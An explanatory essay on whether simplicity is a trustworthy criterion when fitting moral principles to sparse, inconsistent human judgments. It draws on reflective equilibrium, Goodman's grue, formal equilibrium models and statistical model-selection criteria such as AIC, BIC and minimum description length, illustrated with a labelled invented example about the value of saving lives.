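# Is simplicity a reliable guide when fitting value principles to sparse and inconsistent human judgments?

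## What does it mean to fit a value principle to human judgments?

Fitting a value principle to human judgments means looking for a general rule about what is good or right that agrees as closely as possible with people's verdicts on particular situations. Moral philosophers do this whenever they test a theory against examples. The word "fitting" comes from statistics, where it means finding a formula whose curve runs close to a set of measured points. Many different curves run close to any modest set of points, so statisticians need another criterion for choosing between them, and they often use simplicity. The economist Robin Hanson drew the comparison with ethics in 2002, and Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, turned it into a method for moral philosophy. Whether simplicity deserves the same trust when the points are judgments about value depends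 on what the judgments are like and what the fitting is for.

### Judgments as points, principles as curves

A case judgment is a person's verdict on one particular situation, real or imagined. In a well-known example, most people judge that a doctor may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five sick ones. Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, treats such a judgment as an input-output pair, where the input is a non-moral description of the situation and the output is the moral verdict.

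A value principle is a general rule that takes the features of a situation and returns how good or right it is. "The right act is the one that saves the most lives" is a value principle. On a plain reading, this principle returns "kill the patient" in the transplant case, so it does not fit that data point.

To turn this into a picture, put some feature of the situation on the horizontal axis (the number of lives saved, say) and how good the outcome is on the vertical axis. Each case judgment is then a dot and each principle a curve. Most moral questions involve more than one feature. Beckstead adds an axis for each, such as total well-being, equality and the number of people, and the curve becomes a surface in a space of many dimensions. He means this literally: moral intuitions are data, and a person's confidence in a moral theory should respond to them as it would in any other inquiry.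 (Plenty of verdicts come as "wrong" or "better than" with no number attached. One can still fit principles to them, by counting agreements instead of measuring distances.)

### Why so many principles fit

Suppose someone judges that saving 10 lives is exactly 10 times as good as saving one, and that saving 100 is exactly 100 times as good. Write both scales in base-10 logarithms, so that 1, 10 and 100 become 0, 1 and 2. The judgments, together with the trivial one that saving one life is as good as saving one life, lie on the straight line y = x. But they also lie on every curve of the form

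y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2),

whatever number c stands for, because the added term is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. The curves part company everywhere else. For a thousand lives x is 3, and the formula gives y = 3 + 6c. If c is 0, saving a thousand lives is a thousand times as good as saving one. If c is 0.5 it is a million times as good, and if c is −0.5 it is no better than saving one.

Nobody believes the last of these, but it fits the three judgments perfectly, so the grounds for rejecting it have to come from outside those judgments. A fourth judgment, at a thousand lives, would determine c, but one could then add another term that equals zero at all four points, and so on for any finite number of judgments. The problem is worst in extrapolation (applying a principle to cases unlike those it was fitted to), though it also affects interpolation (applying it to cases between them).

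Sparse data have this effect even when they contain no errors. Real judgments are also inconsistent. The same person may answer a question differently on another day or when it is worded differently. A curve has only one height at each point on the horizontal axis, so it can't pass through two different answers to the same question. Likewise, no principle can match all the judgments when some of them conflict. Two quite different principles can have about the same total error but miss different judgments, and the judgments alone give no reason to choose between them.

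### Two kinds of error, and two ways to fit badly

When a principle and a judgment disagree, the fault may lie with the judgment. One can split a judgment into three parts:

judgment = right answer + shared error + random error.

Random error, such as that caused by a lapse of attention or a passing mood, varies independently from one judgment to the next, so it averages out. If single judgments typically miss by an amount s, the average of n of them typically misses by s divided by the square root of n, so averaging a hundred judgments cuts the typical error to a tenth. Shared error, also called bias, pushes many judgments the same way, and averaging does not reduce it. Beckstead illustrates the difference with two compasses. One swings randomly but points north on average, so an observer can find north by watching it for long enough. Someone has reset the other so that it swings around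 a wrong direction. It still gives some information about where north is, but watching it for longer only gives a more exact reading of the wrong direction.

Overfitting is matching the errors in the data as well as the pattern, with the result that the curve predicts new cases worse. The usual way to do it is to keep adding adjustable parts to a formula until it passes through nearly every point. Powers finds an example in Kant, whose principle that one must treat humanity in every person as an end draws no line between men and women. Kant nonetheless accepted the husband's superiority in marriage, as most people around him did. To make the principle return that verdict, one has to attach a special clause about husbands and wives. The clause buys agreement with one judgment, and it then implies that unequal incomes and an unequal public life are acceptable too. (This is a description of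 the resulting theory. Powers makes no claim that Kant reasoned his way to it like this.)

The example mixes the two kinds of error, though. In textbook overfitting, the curve matches random error, and new data expose the mistake because their random errors are different. That is why statisticians usually set some cases aside during the fitting and then check the curve against them. But if someone had set aside a few of the judgments common in Kant's day, those judgments would probably have supported the special clause, because the people who made them shared the prejudice. Powers has other doubts about holding out cases in ethics. It is unclear how to pick them and whether there are enough good judgments to spare any. Nor can anyone check a moral prediction by observation, as one can check a forecast of clouds.

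Underfitting is the opposite fault, where a principle is too simple to capture the real pattern. For example, "All outcomes are equally good" is about as simple as a value principle can be, but it contradicts every judgment that one outcome is better than another.

### Where a preference for simplicity comes in

One way to trade closeness against simplicity is to give each principle a prior, which is the probability one assigns to it before consulting the judgments. Bayes' rule then says how the judgments should change that probability:

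probability of the principle given the judgments ∝ prior × probability of the judgments given the principle.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor measures fit, and calculating it requires an assumption about how accurate the judgments are. A large mismatch between a principle and a judgment counts heavily against the principle if judgments are very accurate, but only slightly if they are sloppy. A simplicity prior gives simpler principles more credence at the start. Suppose a simple principle starts with four times the credence of a complicated one, but people's judgments are twice as probable if the complicated one is true. The simple principle is still favored by two to one.

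Simplicity is only one factor that can shape a prior. Beckstead also lists background knowledge and hunches about which hypotheses are likely, and he declines to recommend any particular mix. Statisticians have formulas for how much worse a simpler curve may fit the data and still be preferred, but those formulas rest on their own assumptions.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers call the method of balancing principles against judgments reflective equilibrium, and they used it long before anyone described it as curve fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), noting that Nelson Goodman had made parallel remarks in 1955 about how people justify rules of logic and induction. One starts from considered judgments, made with adequate information,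 a calm mind and no personal stake, and proposes principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, one revises either of them until they agree. Even the firmest convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, are only "provisional fixed points". In the narrow version, the principles mostly follow the initial judgments, apart from small repairs. In the wide version, one also weighs rival principles and the arguments for them, which may change one's views a great deal.

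Most of this can be described as curve fitting. Discarding judgments made in anger is like discarding readings from a faulty instrument, and giving up a judgment because it contradicts an attractive principle is like attributing a point's distance from the curve to measurement error. When a judgment and a principle conflict, *A Theory of Justice* allows revising either one. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, finds no rule in the method for choosing between them, and mentions simplicity as one extra demand that a philosopher might place on the principles. Rawls also accepted that even one person might reach different equilibria, as one would expect if many curves fit the same judgments.

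The match is not perfect, because considered judgments can be of any generality, while a case judgment is always about a particular situation. "One ought to keep one's promises" may count as a starting judgment alongside a verdict on a particular broken promise, but such a general conviction fits more naturally into the prior.

### What the principle should get right

A statistician who weighs people on a faulty scale might want to know their true weights or what the scale will read tomorrow. If the scale always adds two kilos, the best answers differ by two kilos. Fitted value principles raise the same issue. They have three possible targets, meaning things one might want such a principle to get right.

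One target is moral truth. Beckstead aims at true values rather than further observations, and Powers assumes moral realism, the view that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks of them. Another target is the values people would endorse after considering the alternatives and the arguments. Rawls's aim was closer to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1974 paper in which he called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that presupposes no objective moral truths, though it adds that some realists treat the same procedure as evidence about those truths. The most modest target is the verdicts people will give next, which may be all a psychologist or pollster wants.

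A preference for simple principles could help with one of these aims and hinder another. Suppose people rate a rescue lower when the question mentions deaths than when it mentions survivors, though the facts are the same. If the aim is to predict people's next verdicts, a principle without a term for this wording effect underfits. If the aim is to find the moral truth, the effect is almost certainly error, and including the term would be a mistake. If the aim is to capture what people would endorse on reflection, whether to include it depends on whether they would disown the effect once someone pointed it out. We can check predictions by collecting more verdicts, and for reflective endorsement we can at least give people time and arguments and see where they settle, but we have no independent measure of moral truth to compare a principle with.

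### An invented example: saving N lives

The numbers in this example are made up. Someone answers the question "How many times better is it to save N lives than to save one?" for four values of N, each under two wordings, giving eight case judgments. In the table, x is the base-10 logarithm of N and y is the base-10 logarithm of the answer, so y = 0 means "equally good", y = 1 means "ten times as good" and y = 2 means "a hundred times as good". The brackets show the answers as ordinary multiples, rounded.

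| Lives saved (N) | x | y, first wording | y, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 (0.8 times) | 0.1 (1.3 times) |
| 10 | 1 | 0.6 (4 times) | 1.0 (10 times) |
| 100 | 2 | 1.2 (16 times) | 1.8 (63 times) |
| 1000 | 3 | 1.9 (79 times) | 2.5 (316 times) |

When N = 1, y must be 0, because saving one life is exactly as good as saving one life. In the other rows, the question alone doesn't determine y.

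There are three candidates for a curve through these points.

- Candidate A is y = x. Every life counts equally, so saving N lives is N times as good as saving one. The formula has no adjustable number in it.
- Candidate B is y = ax, with a single number a, below 1, to estimate from the judgments. Without the logarithms, saving N lives is N^a times as good as saving one, so further lives count for less. If a were 0.5, for instance, saving 100 lives would be 10 times as good as saving one. Setting a to 1 would turn B back into A.
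- Candidate C is a list of four separate values of y, one for each N in the table, each chosen freely to suit the judgments in its row. No principle connects them, and for 50 lives or 10,000 the list has no entry.

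## What makes one value principle simpler than another?

One way to measure a theory's simplicity is to count its adjustable numbers. Of the three candidates for the value of saving N lives, A is the simplest by this measure, because it has none, while B has one and C has four. People may also call an ethical theory simple because it takes few words to state, recognizes only one kind of value, has no exceptions, or gives verdicts that change smoothly from case to case. These measures sometimes give different rankings, and they all depend on the language or scale used to state the theory.

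### Five measures and three theories

Here are three theories about which option a person ought to choose, each in one English sentence.

- The total view, which is the plainest form of utilitarianism: "Choose the option with the greatest total well-being."
- The equality view: "Choose the option with the greatest total well-being minus k times its variance." The variance measures how unequal people's well-being is, and k is an adjustable number for how much inequality matters.
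- The no-killing view: "Choose the option with the greatest total well-being, but never kill an innocent person."

| Measure | Total view | Equality view | No-killing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Words in the sentence above | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Basic kinds of value | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Exceptions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smoothness | smooth | smooth | sudden jump |

The total view is at least as simple as either rival on every measure in the table. Whether the equality view is simpler than the no-killing view depends on the measure. The no-killing view has fewer adjustable numbers and fewer basic values (unless one counts the ban on killing as a value in its own right). The equality view has no exceptions, and its ratings change gradually as lives get better or worse, whereas under the no-killing view an option can go from best to forbidden as soon as it requires a killing.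 The equality view is also one word shorter, but the two are equally long if "an innocent person" is changed to "the innocent". A philosopher who wanted to use simplicity to choose between these two views would have to say which measure counts, and why.

Word count is a crude version of description length, the number of symbols needed to state a principle in a given language. Description length puts exceptions and adjustable numbers on a common scale, since both take up symbols. It also counts k = 0.4837 as more complex than k = 0.5 because it has more digits, while a count of adjustable numbers treats the two alike.

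Statisticians nevertheless most often count adjustable numbers, or parameters, because their standard penalties for complexity depend on that count. Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, argues that the count is a poor measure of simplicity. People find sin(x) simpler than sin(x) + cos(x), though neither has any parameters. It can also be unclear what to count. The formula a·b/r² seems to have two parameters, a and b, but only their product affects the curve, so they could be treated as a single parameter. In Newton's law of gravity, however, a and b would be the masses of two different bodies, and Bonk thinks it ad hoc to merge them just to suit a theory of model selection.

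The same thing can happen in ethics. Suppose a principle discounts help to strangers by one factor for distance and by another for foreign nationality. If all the case judgments are about distant foreigners, only the product of the two factors affects the fit. The two factors still express different moral ideas, and a case about a foreigner next door would separate their effects. A curve with few parameters can also be very flexible. By adjusting b alone, one can bring y = sin(bx) as close as one likes to almost any set of points with heights between −1 and 1.

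Exceptions are no easier to count. "Never kill, except in self-defense or in a just war" has two exceptions. If "murder" means killing in any other circumstances, "Never murder" forbids the same acts and has none. One can also reduce the number of basic values by renaming them. Someone who values pleasure, knowledge and friendship can call the bundle "flourishing" and claim to value only one thing.

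### What the word "well-being" hides

"Well-being" may be a bundle of this kind. The total view takes only eight words because it leaves "well-being" undefined, and nobody can apply the view without knowing what well-being consists of. It might be pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as health and friendship. If it is pleasure, one needs a way to weigh a short, intense pain against a long, mild one. If it is a list, each item needs a weight, and the table should no longer list the total view as having a single basic value.

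A utilitarian principle also has to specify whose well-being to add up. If animals count, it needs a way to compare a hen's well-being with a person's. If future people count, it has to cover choices that affect how many of them there will be. Adding a person with a mildly good life raises the total but can lower the average, so maximizing the average rules out some options that maximize the total. Each of these details makes the principle longer, and some add new adjustable numbers.

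All three theories in the table use the word "well-being", so defining it adds the same complexity to each. A defender of the total view can therefore ignore that definition when comparing those three, but not when the rival is a set of duties like "Keep your promises and tell the truth". Those duties don't mention well-being, but they need definitions of their own (does a promise made under threat count?). Nobody has written out utilitarianism or common-sense morality in full, so people who find utilitarianism simpler are comparing abbreviated versions of the two.

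### Changing the language

Nelson Goodman devised the standard example of how simplicity depends on language. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" are equally short and fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

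The definition of "grue" needs a date only if one starts with "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up speaking of "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colors, would instead need the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

A moral version is easy to construct. Let the "tally" of a group be the number of people in it up to 1,000, plus a half for each person beyond that. "The value of a rescue is proportional to the number of people saved" and "The value of a rescue is proportional to the tally of people saved" are about equally short. They agree on every rescue of up to 1,000 people, which covers all the cases in the invented example. A million people have a tally of 500,500, so for a rescue of that size the two principles differ by a factor of almost two. Someone who used "tally" as the basic term would have to define "number" as the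 tally up to 1,000, with every unit after that counting double.

A change of scale can have a similar effect without any strange vocabulary. Candidate B is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. On ordinary axes it is the curve N^a, which flattens out as N grows. Now take a rival rule on which saving N lives is 1 + b(N − 1) times as good as saving one. This is a straight line on ordinary axes and a curve on logarithmic ones. Each rule has one adjustable number. If a is 0.5 and b is 1/11, both rules make saving 100 lives exactly 10 times as good as saving one. For 10,000 lives, B gives 100 times and its rival gives 910 times. Someone who prefers straight lines will choose B on one kind of graph paper and its rival on the other. (Candidate A is straight on both.)

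Bonk avoids this difficulty by assuming that scientists have fixed their scales before they start fitting, since otherwise simplicity might become a matter of convention. That is reasonable for length or temperature, which have established instruments, and lives have a natural scale because we can count them. But goodness has no agreed unit, and asking how many times better one rescue is than another already assumes that ratios of goodness make sense.

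### How much the choice of language can matter

There is a mathematical limit to how far two languages can disagree about description length. Gilboa and Samuelson (2009), in *Preferring Simplicity*, cite Ray Solomonoff for it, and it is usually called the invariance theorem. Let K₁(t) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the principle t in one general-purpose programming language, and K₂(t) the length of the shortest program for it in another. Then there is a constant c, the same for every principle, such that

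|K₁(t) − K₂(t)| ≤ c.

The proof uses a translator. Putting an interpreter for language 2, written in language 1, in front of a language 2 program turns it into a language 1 program. The interpreter has the same length whatever program follows it. A second interpreter translates in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer one.

So if one principle is shorter than another by more than 2c bits in one language, it is also shorter in the other. For smaller gaps, the order may be reversed. Suppose c is 100 bits, about 12 typed characters. Changing the language can then shift the difference in length between two principles by up to 200 bits. Under a common simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a principle's credence, so one judgment that is twice as probable under the longer principle as under the shorter one offsets one bit. In the worst case, it would take 200 such judgments to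 offset the choice of language, and the invented example contains eight. The effect may well be smaller, because a new language might lengthen both principles by about the same amount, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The theorem is reassuring only when there is so much evidence that a fixed number of bits no longer matters.

Gilboa and Samuelson's own result is similar. They imagine an agent who predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, such as whether a bus runs each half-day, and who always adopts a theory that fits everything observed so far. An agent with no further preference among those theories does no better than chance, because for every fitting theory that predicts a one, another predicts a zero. An agent who always picks the simplest fitting theory eventually predicts perfectly, if the sequence contains no random errors and follows a rule on the agent's list of theories.

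Almost any ranking of theories by simplicity will eventually lead an agent to the true theory, or to one that makes identical predictions. The proof requires only that each theory has finitely many others ranked as at least as simple. Any theory ranked ahead of the true one that predicts differently will eventually make a false prediction, and the agent will move on to the next. Gilboa and Samuelson conclude that "no particular measure of simplicity can be singled out as the right one". The ranking could equally come from taste or a sense of what is plausible.

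This helps someone who can keep testing predictions indefinitely. A speaker of tallies and a speaker of numbers would agree once they had heard enough reliable verdicts about groups of more than 1,000 people. Until then, each keeps the principle that is simpler in their own language, and neither has evidence for switching. Moral philosophers have few judgments and no observations to test their predictions against, so they can't count on reaching the point where the order stops mattering.

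### Can anything fix the right language?

According to Bonk, experience determines what counts as simpler. In his account, a scientist chooses a stock of basic functions and writes every other function as a sum of them. Each function has an index of simplicity between 0 and 1, and the index of a sum can't be higher than the product of the indices of its parts. Two basic functions with indices of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, make a sum with an index of at most 0.2. A function's index therefore depends on the stock. A sine wave is a basic function in a stock of waves, but in a stock of powers of x it has to be written as an infinite sum, and its index is 0.

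The index of each basic function depends on how often scientists have used it successfully. Straight lines count as simple because they have worked often, and sine waves have become simple for electrical engineers for the same reason. Bonk compares this to Goodman's solution to the problem of "grue", which favors predicates with a good record of past use. If Bonk is right, preferring simplicity is ordinary induction: this kind of formula has usually worked, so it will probably work again.

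Applying this to ethics requires a record of past successes. Psychologists can compile one if the aim is to predict the verdicts people will give next, by noting which kinds of formula have predicted people's answers in earlier studies. But if the aim is to find moral truth, there is no such record, because there is no independent measure of moral truth. A principle's past agreement with confident judgments can't serve as one, since those judgments are the same sort of data that the principle has to fit.

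Other philosophers hope that the structure of the world determines which language we should use to measure simplicity. David Lewis held that some properties are perfectly natural, with mass and charge as likely examples, and that other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of these. On this view, "green" is more natural than "grue" because its definition is shorter. But definitions of "well-being" and "promise" in terms of mass and charge would both be unimaginably long, and nobody can tell which, if either, is shorter. A moral realist might say instead that ethics has natural properties of its own, and that well-being is one of them and tallies are not. But to know which properties those are, we would already have to know a good deal about what matters morally, which the simplicity prior was supposed to help us find out.

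A more modest proposal is to use the concepts people share. This also rules out "grue" and tallies, which nobody uses outside philosophy. But it makes many other principles short to state. "Murder", "cruel" and "fair" are ordinary words too, so "Be fair" is shorter than any statement of utilitarianism. Shared concepts can also include shared prejudices. In Kant's day, "husband" and "wife" implied different rights, so the special clause about marriage that Powers used as an example of overfitting would have added very few words.

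How serious this problem is depends on what the principles are meant to capture. People presumably judge cases using their shared concepts, so those concepts are the obvious choice for predicting their verdicts. They are a starting point for finding out what people would endorse on reflection, since reflection may lead someone to give up a concept along with a judgment. Using them as a guide to moral truth requires a separate argument that they pick out what matters.

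Some simplicity rankings stay the same in most languages. The no-killing view is the total view plus a clause, and candidate A is candidate B with its adjustable number set to 1. Either ranking would reverse only in a language that had a ready-made expression for the more complicated principle and none for the simpler one. When neither principle contains the other, as with the equality view and the no-killing view, the ranking depends more on the language.

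### Simplicity as part of a score

Even with a fixed language and measure, one must decide how much simplicity counts against fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built this decision into a version of reflective equilibrium that a computer can run. Their model starts from a finite pool of sentences, together with a fixed list of which sentences entail which. An agent's commitments are the sentences the agent accepts, which can be case judgments or more general convictions. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the pool that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

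score = α_A · account + α_S · systematicity + α_F · faithfulness.

The three weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Each of the other terms equals 1 − x², where x measures a shortfall:

- For account, x is the number of mismatches between the commitments and the theory's content, divided by the size of the pool (a sentence and its negation count as one). A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail counts as a full mismatch. A consequence of the theory on which the agent has no view counts as 0.3.
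- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- For faithfulness, x is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed, again divided by the size of the pool.

The computer first finds the theory with the highest score for the initial commitments. It then finds the commitments with the highest score for that theory, and keeps revising the two in turn until neither changes.

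In this model, fewer principles count as simpler. "It is always obligatory to save the largest number of lives possible" has a systematicity of exactly 1, because x is zero when there is only one principle. But any other single sentence would also score 1, including a verdict on one particular case or a principle with ten clauses. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores how complicated each principle is. They propose keeping complicated principles, and predicates like "grue", out of the pool from the start, so someone has to decide what language to use before the model runs. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model at length in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, which includes an appendix, *Alternative Systematicity Measures*, on this measure's shortcomings and possible replacements.

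One of the original examples illustrates the role of the weights. The pool has seven sentences and their negations. Sentence 1 entails 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 entails 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. The agent begins by accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. No single principle covers all five, and the computer selects 2 and 3 as the theory (1 and 7 would have scored the same). The agent then gives up 4, which contradicts the theory, and accepts everything the theory entails.

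At this point, sentence 3 is a principle that explains nothing except itself. If the computer removes it from the theory, one commitment out of seven goes unexplained, and account falls from 1 to 1 − (1/7)², or about 0.98. Systematicity rises by the same amount, from about 0.98 to 1. Whichever of the two has the larger weight therefore decides the matter. Beisbart and colleagues gave account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10, so sentence 3 drops out of the theory and, one step later, out of the commitments too. If account and systematicity exchange weights, sentence 3 stays and the process stops there. (Even with the exchanged weights, the state without sentence 3 has a slightly higher total score, 0.992 against 0.991. The process doesn't reach it because it never revises theory and commitments at the same time.)

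The exchange is realistic. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) gave account a weight of 0.55 and systematicity a weight of 0.35. He had searched for weights that often bring the process to full equilibrium, where the score is as high as possible and the theory entails all and only the agent's commitments. This is a sensible way to get a well-behaved simulation, but it isn't evidence that people who weigh simplicity this way end up with better values.

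The process seemed fairly robust in the original simulations. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points with their own weights, and 95% of the runs ended in a state with the highest possible score. Of those, 75% were full equilibria. When they instead varied the weights at random, using their four main examples, the figures were 88% and 65%. These percentages measure how often the process finds a best state under the weights used, and changing the weights can change which state is best. Freivogel and Cacean later simulated four versions of the model under a much wider range of conditions, but declined to draw any general conclusion about how well the versions perform because the results depended so heavily on the weights and the size of the pool.

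Fixed weights don't guarantee a single answer either. Freivogel took 13,000 randomly generated sets of entailments and started two agents with different commitments on each. The process brought the agents closer together but did not produce a unique result. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which every individual always reaches an equilibrium, and found that a community still rarely settles on a small number of them.

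Beisbart and colleagues list several ways the weights could be set, without choosing between them. The method might require particular weights, the right weights might vary with the topic, or each person might be free to choose. If people are free to choose, two people can start from the same judgments, follow the same procedure correctly and end up with different principles, because one gives simplicity more weight than the other.

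## Why does preferring simpler models work in statistics?

Preferring simpler models can improve predictions because a simple model has fewer numbers to estimate, which gives random errors in the data fewer ways to distort it. But a simple model may also be unable to represent the real pattern. The formulas statisticians use for this trade-off rely on assumptions about how errors arise and where new cases come from, and applying the formulas to ethics means making those assumptions there too.

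A model here is a family of curves that share a formula. Candidate B in the invented example is a model, and y = 0.7x is one of its curves.

### Bias and variance

Suppose people's verdicts on a situation x follow a pattern f(x) plus a random error e, so that y = f(x) + e. The error averages zero, and its square averages σ². Someone collects a set of judgments, fits a model to them and gets a curve g. Another set of judgments would have contained different random errors and produced a slightly different curve. Let m(x) be the average height, at x, of all the curves that the same procedure would produce from many such sets. The amount by which g misses a new verdict then has three parts:

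y − g(x) = [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − g(x)] + e.

Now square both sides and average over all the sets of judgments one might have collected and all the new verdicts one might get. The products of different parts average to zero, because m − g and e both average zero and the new verdict's error is independent of the errors that shaped g. That leaves

average squared error = (f − m)² + average of (g − m)² + σ².

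The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far off the model is on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the fitted curve moves about from one set of judgments to the next. No curve can remove σ². (Here "bias" means a fault of the fitted curve. Shared error in the judgments is already inside f, so the formula treats it as part of the pattern.)

For ordinary least-squares fits, which minimize the sum of the squared misses, the variance averages kσ²/n over the data points, where k is the number of adjustable numbers and n is the number of judgments. In the invented example, with eight judgments and an assumed σ of 0.3, the variance is 0 for candidate A (y = x), 0.011 for B (y = ax) and 0.045 for C (a separate value in each row). If the real pattern is y = 0.75x, B and C have no bias, but A's squared bias averages 0.219, so B predicts best and A worst.

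If the real pattern is y = 0.97x, A's squared bias is only 0.003. A then predicts better than B, even though A is false and B includes the real pattern, because eight judgments are too few to estimate the parameter a accurately enough. With 80 judgments spread over the same four values of N, B's variance would fall to 0.001 and B would predict better. A simpler model can therefore predict better without being any more likely to be true.

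### Akaike's criterion

Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because nobody knows f, and the fit to the existing data is a poor substitute. Fitting bends a curve toward the random errors in its data, so its squared error per data point on that data is, on average, kσ²/n lower than that of the best curve in its family. On new data, its error is higher than the best curve's by the same amount. A model's error on the existing data therefore underestimates its error on new data by 2kσ²/n on average, and a fair comparison has to add that back.

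In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike derived a correction of this kind for a much wider class of models. When the random errors follow a bell curve of unknown width, his criterion, known as AIC, is

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k,

where RSS is the sum of the squared misses and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...*, explained to philosophers why this matters. On the traditional view, data cannot indicate what form a curve should take, so prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory has to settle it. Akaike's result allows the data themselves to support an estimate of how accurately each form will predict. It does not require a prior belief that the world is simple.

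| Candidate | k | Squared error (RSS) | AIC | AIC with small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: y = x | 0 | 2.32 | −9.9 | −7.2 |
| B: y = ax | 1 | 0.469 | −20.7 | −16.3 |
| C: four separate values | 4 | 0.46 | −14.8 | 17.2 |

B scores best, with a at about 0.74, which makes saving 100 lives about 31 times as good as saving one. C fits very slightly better than B, but its penalty is 6 points higher. A has no penalty but fits far worse.

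AIC is an approximation for large samples, and eight judgments is a very small sample. The usual correction adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1) to each score, where K is k plus one because the width of the bell curve is also estimated. (Counting the width adds another 2 to every score, which doesn't affect the comparisons.) The correction adds 0.7 for A, 2.4 for B and 30 for C. B still has the best score, but C drops from second place to last.

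AIC estimates how well a model will predict more data of the same kind. It isn't designed to find the true model. If A were exactly true, B would still get the better AIC about 16% of the time, however many judgments there were.

AIC's penalty counts only adjustable numbers. Bonk rejects that count as a measure of simplicity, so he also denies that AIC shows simplicity to be a guide to truth. In ethics, AIC is useful for deciding whether to estimate a discount on further lives. It doesn't support a utilitarian's objection to the extra clause in the no-killing view, because an exception adds no adjustable number and so doesn't increase the penalty.

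### The marginal likelihood

Bayesian statistics penalizes flexible models too, and the penalty appears even when every model starts with the same credence. Instead of judging a model by its best-fitting curve, a Bayesian averages over all its curves. The result is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data given the model as a whole:

P(data | M) = ∫ P(data | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and p(θ | M) for the prior over their values. A flexible model can fit many different data sets. Since the probabilities it assigns to all possible data sets must add up to 1, it can't make any one of them very probable.

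Applying this to the invented example requires choosing priors. Suppose again that σ is 0.3, and that a is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and each of C's four values anywhere between −1 and 4. At their best settings, B and C make the eight answers almost equally probable (C is ahead by 5%). Averaging over all settings reduces the probability B gives the answers to 14% of its best, and C's to about 0.013%, because the great majority of C's settings fit very badly. B ends up about 1,000 times as probable as C. It is also about 4,000 times as probable as A, because A fits too badly, even though averaging doesn't reduce its probability.

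These figures depend heavily on the priors. Doubling the range for each of C's values would make C 16 times less probable, even with the same judgments, but a prior on which C's four values probably lie close to a straight line would penalize C very little. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the same point about a standard textbook example, in which the marginal likelihood is highest for polynomials of medium order. (A polynomial is a sum of powers of x, each multiplied by a coefficient, and its order is the highest power.) He calls the result an artifact of a bad prior that treats all the coefficients alike. If the prior makes small coefficients more likely for higher powers, a polynomial of very high order can have a higher marginal likelihood than one of medium order. So the Bayesian penalty applies to models whose priors spread probability over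 a wide range of possibilities, and a model with a long formula need not have such a prior.

When there are many data, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates this calculation without requiring anyone to specify the priors:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n.

For eight judgments ln n is 2.08, so the BIC scores of −9.9 for A, −20.6 for B and −14.5 for C are close to the AIC scores. For 1,000 judgments, the penalty for each adjustable number would be 6.9 points instead of 2. The heavier penalty reflects a different aim, since the marginal likelihood is used to compare models by how probable they are. If the true model is among the candidates, it will almost certainly get the best BIC once there are enough data.

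### The shortest message

Another method, minimum description length, treats the choice of a model as a problem of compression. Imagine sending the eight answers to someone who already knows which values of N the questions used. One way is to send a formula and then the amounts by which the answers depart from it. The best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model.

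An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so data that fit the model well take few bits. The message also includes the model's adjustable numbers, but only to as many digits as the data justify. Sending a as 0.74 instead of 0.742857, for example, raises the squared error by only 0.0002. More data justify more digits, and each adjustable number takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits. With this approximation, the total message length is BIC divided by 1.39, apart from a constant. B's message is about 8 bits shorter than A's and 4 bits shorter than C's.

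This method is meant only to capture the regularity in the data, so none of the candidates has to be true. It does require the sender and receiver to agree on a code in advance. The penalty of ½ log₂ n assumes that both already know the formula y = ax. If the formula must also be described, the length of the description again depends on the language used.

### Balancing fit and simplicity by eye

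Philosophers weigh principles against their judgments without a formula, and people who choose curves that way tend to overfit slightly. Johnson, Jin and Keil (2014), in *Simplicity and Goodness-of-Fit in Explanation*, showed 75 people 16 scatterplots of 41 points each. AIC and BIC both favored a quadratic curve (order 2) for half of the plots and a cubic (order 3) for the other half. Participants chose between the best-fitting curves of orders 1 to 4. Choices that matched AIC and BIC would have averaged 2.5, but theirs averaged 2.72. It made no difference whether the question asked for the curve that best represented the data or the one that would best predict a new sample.

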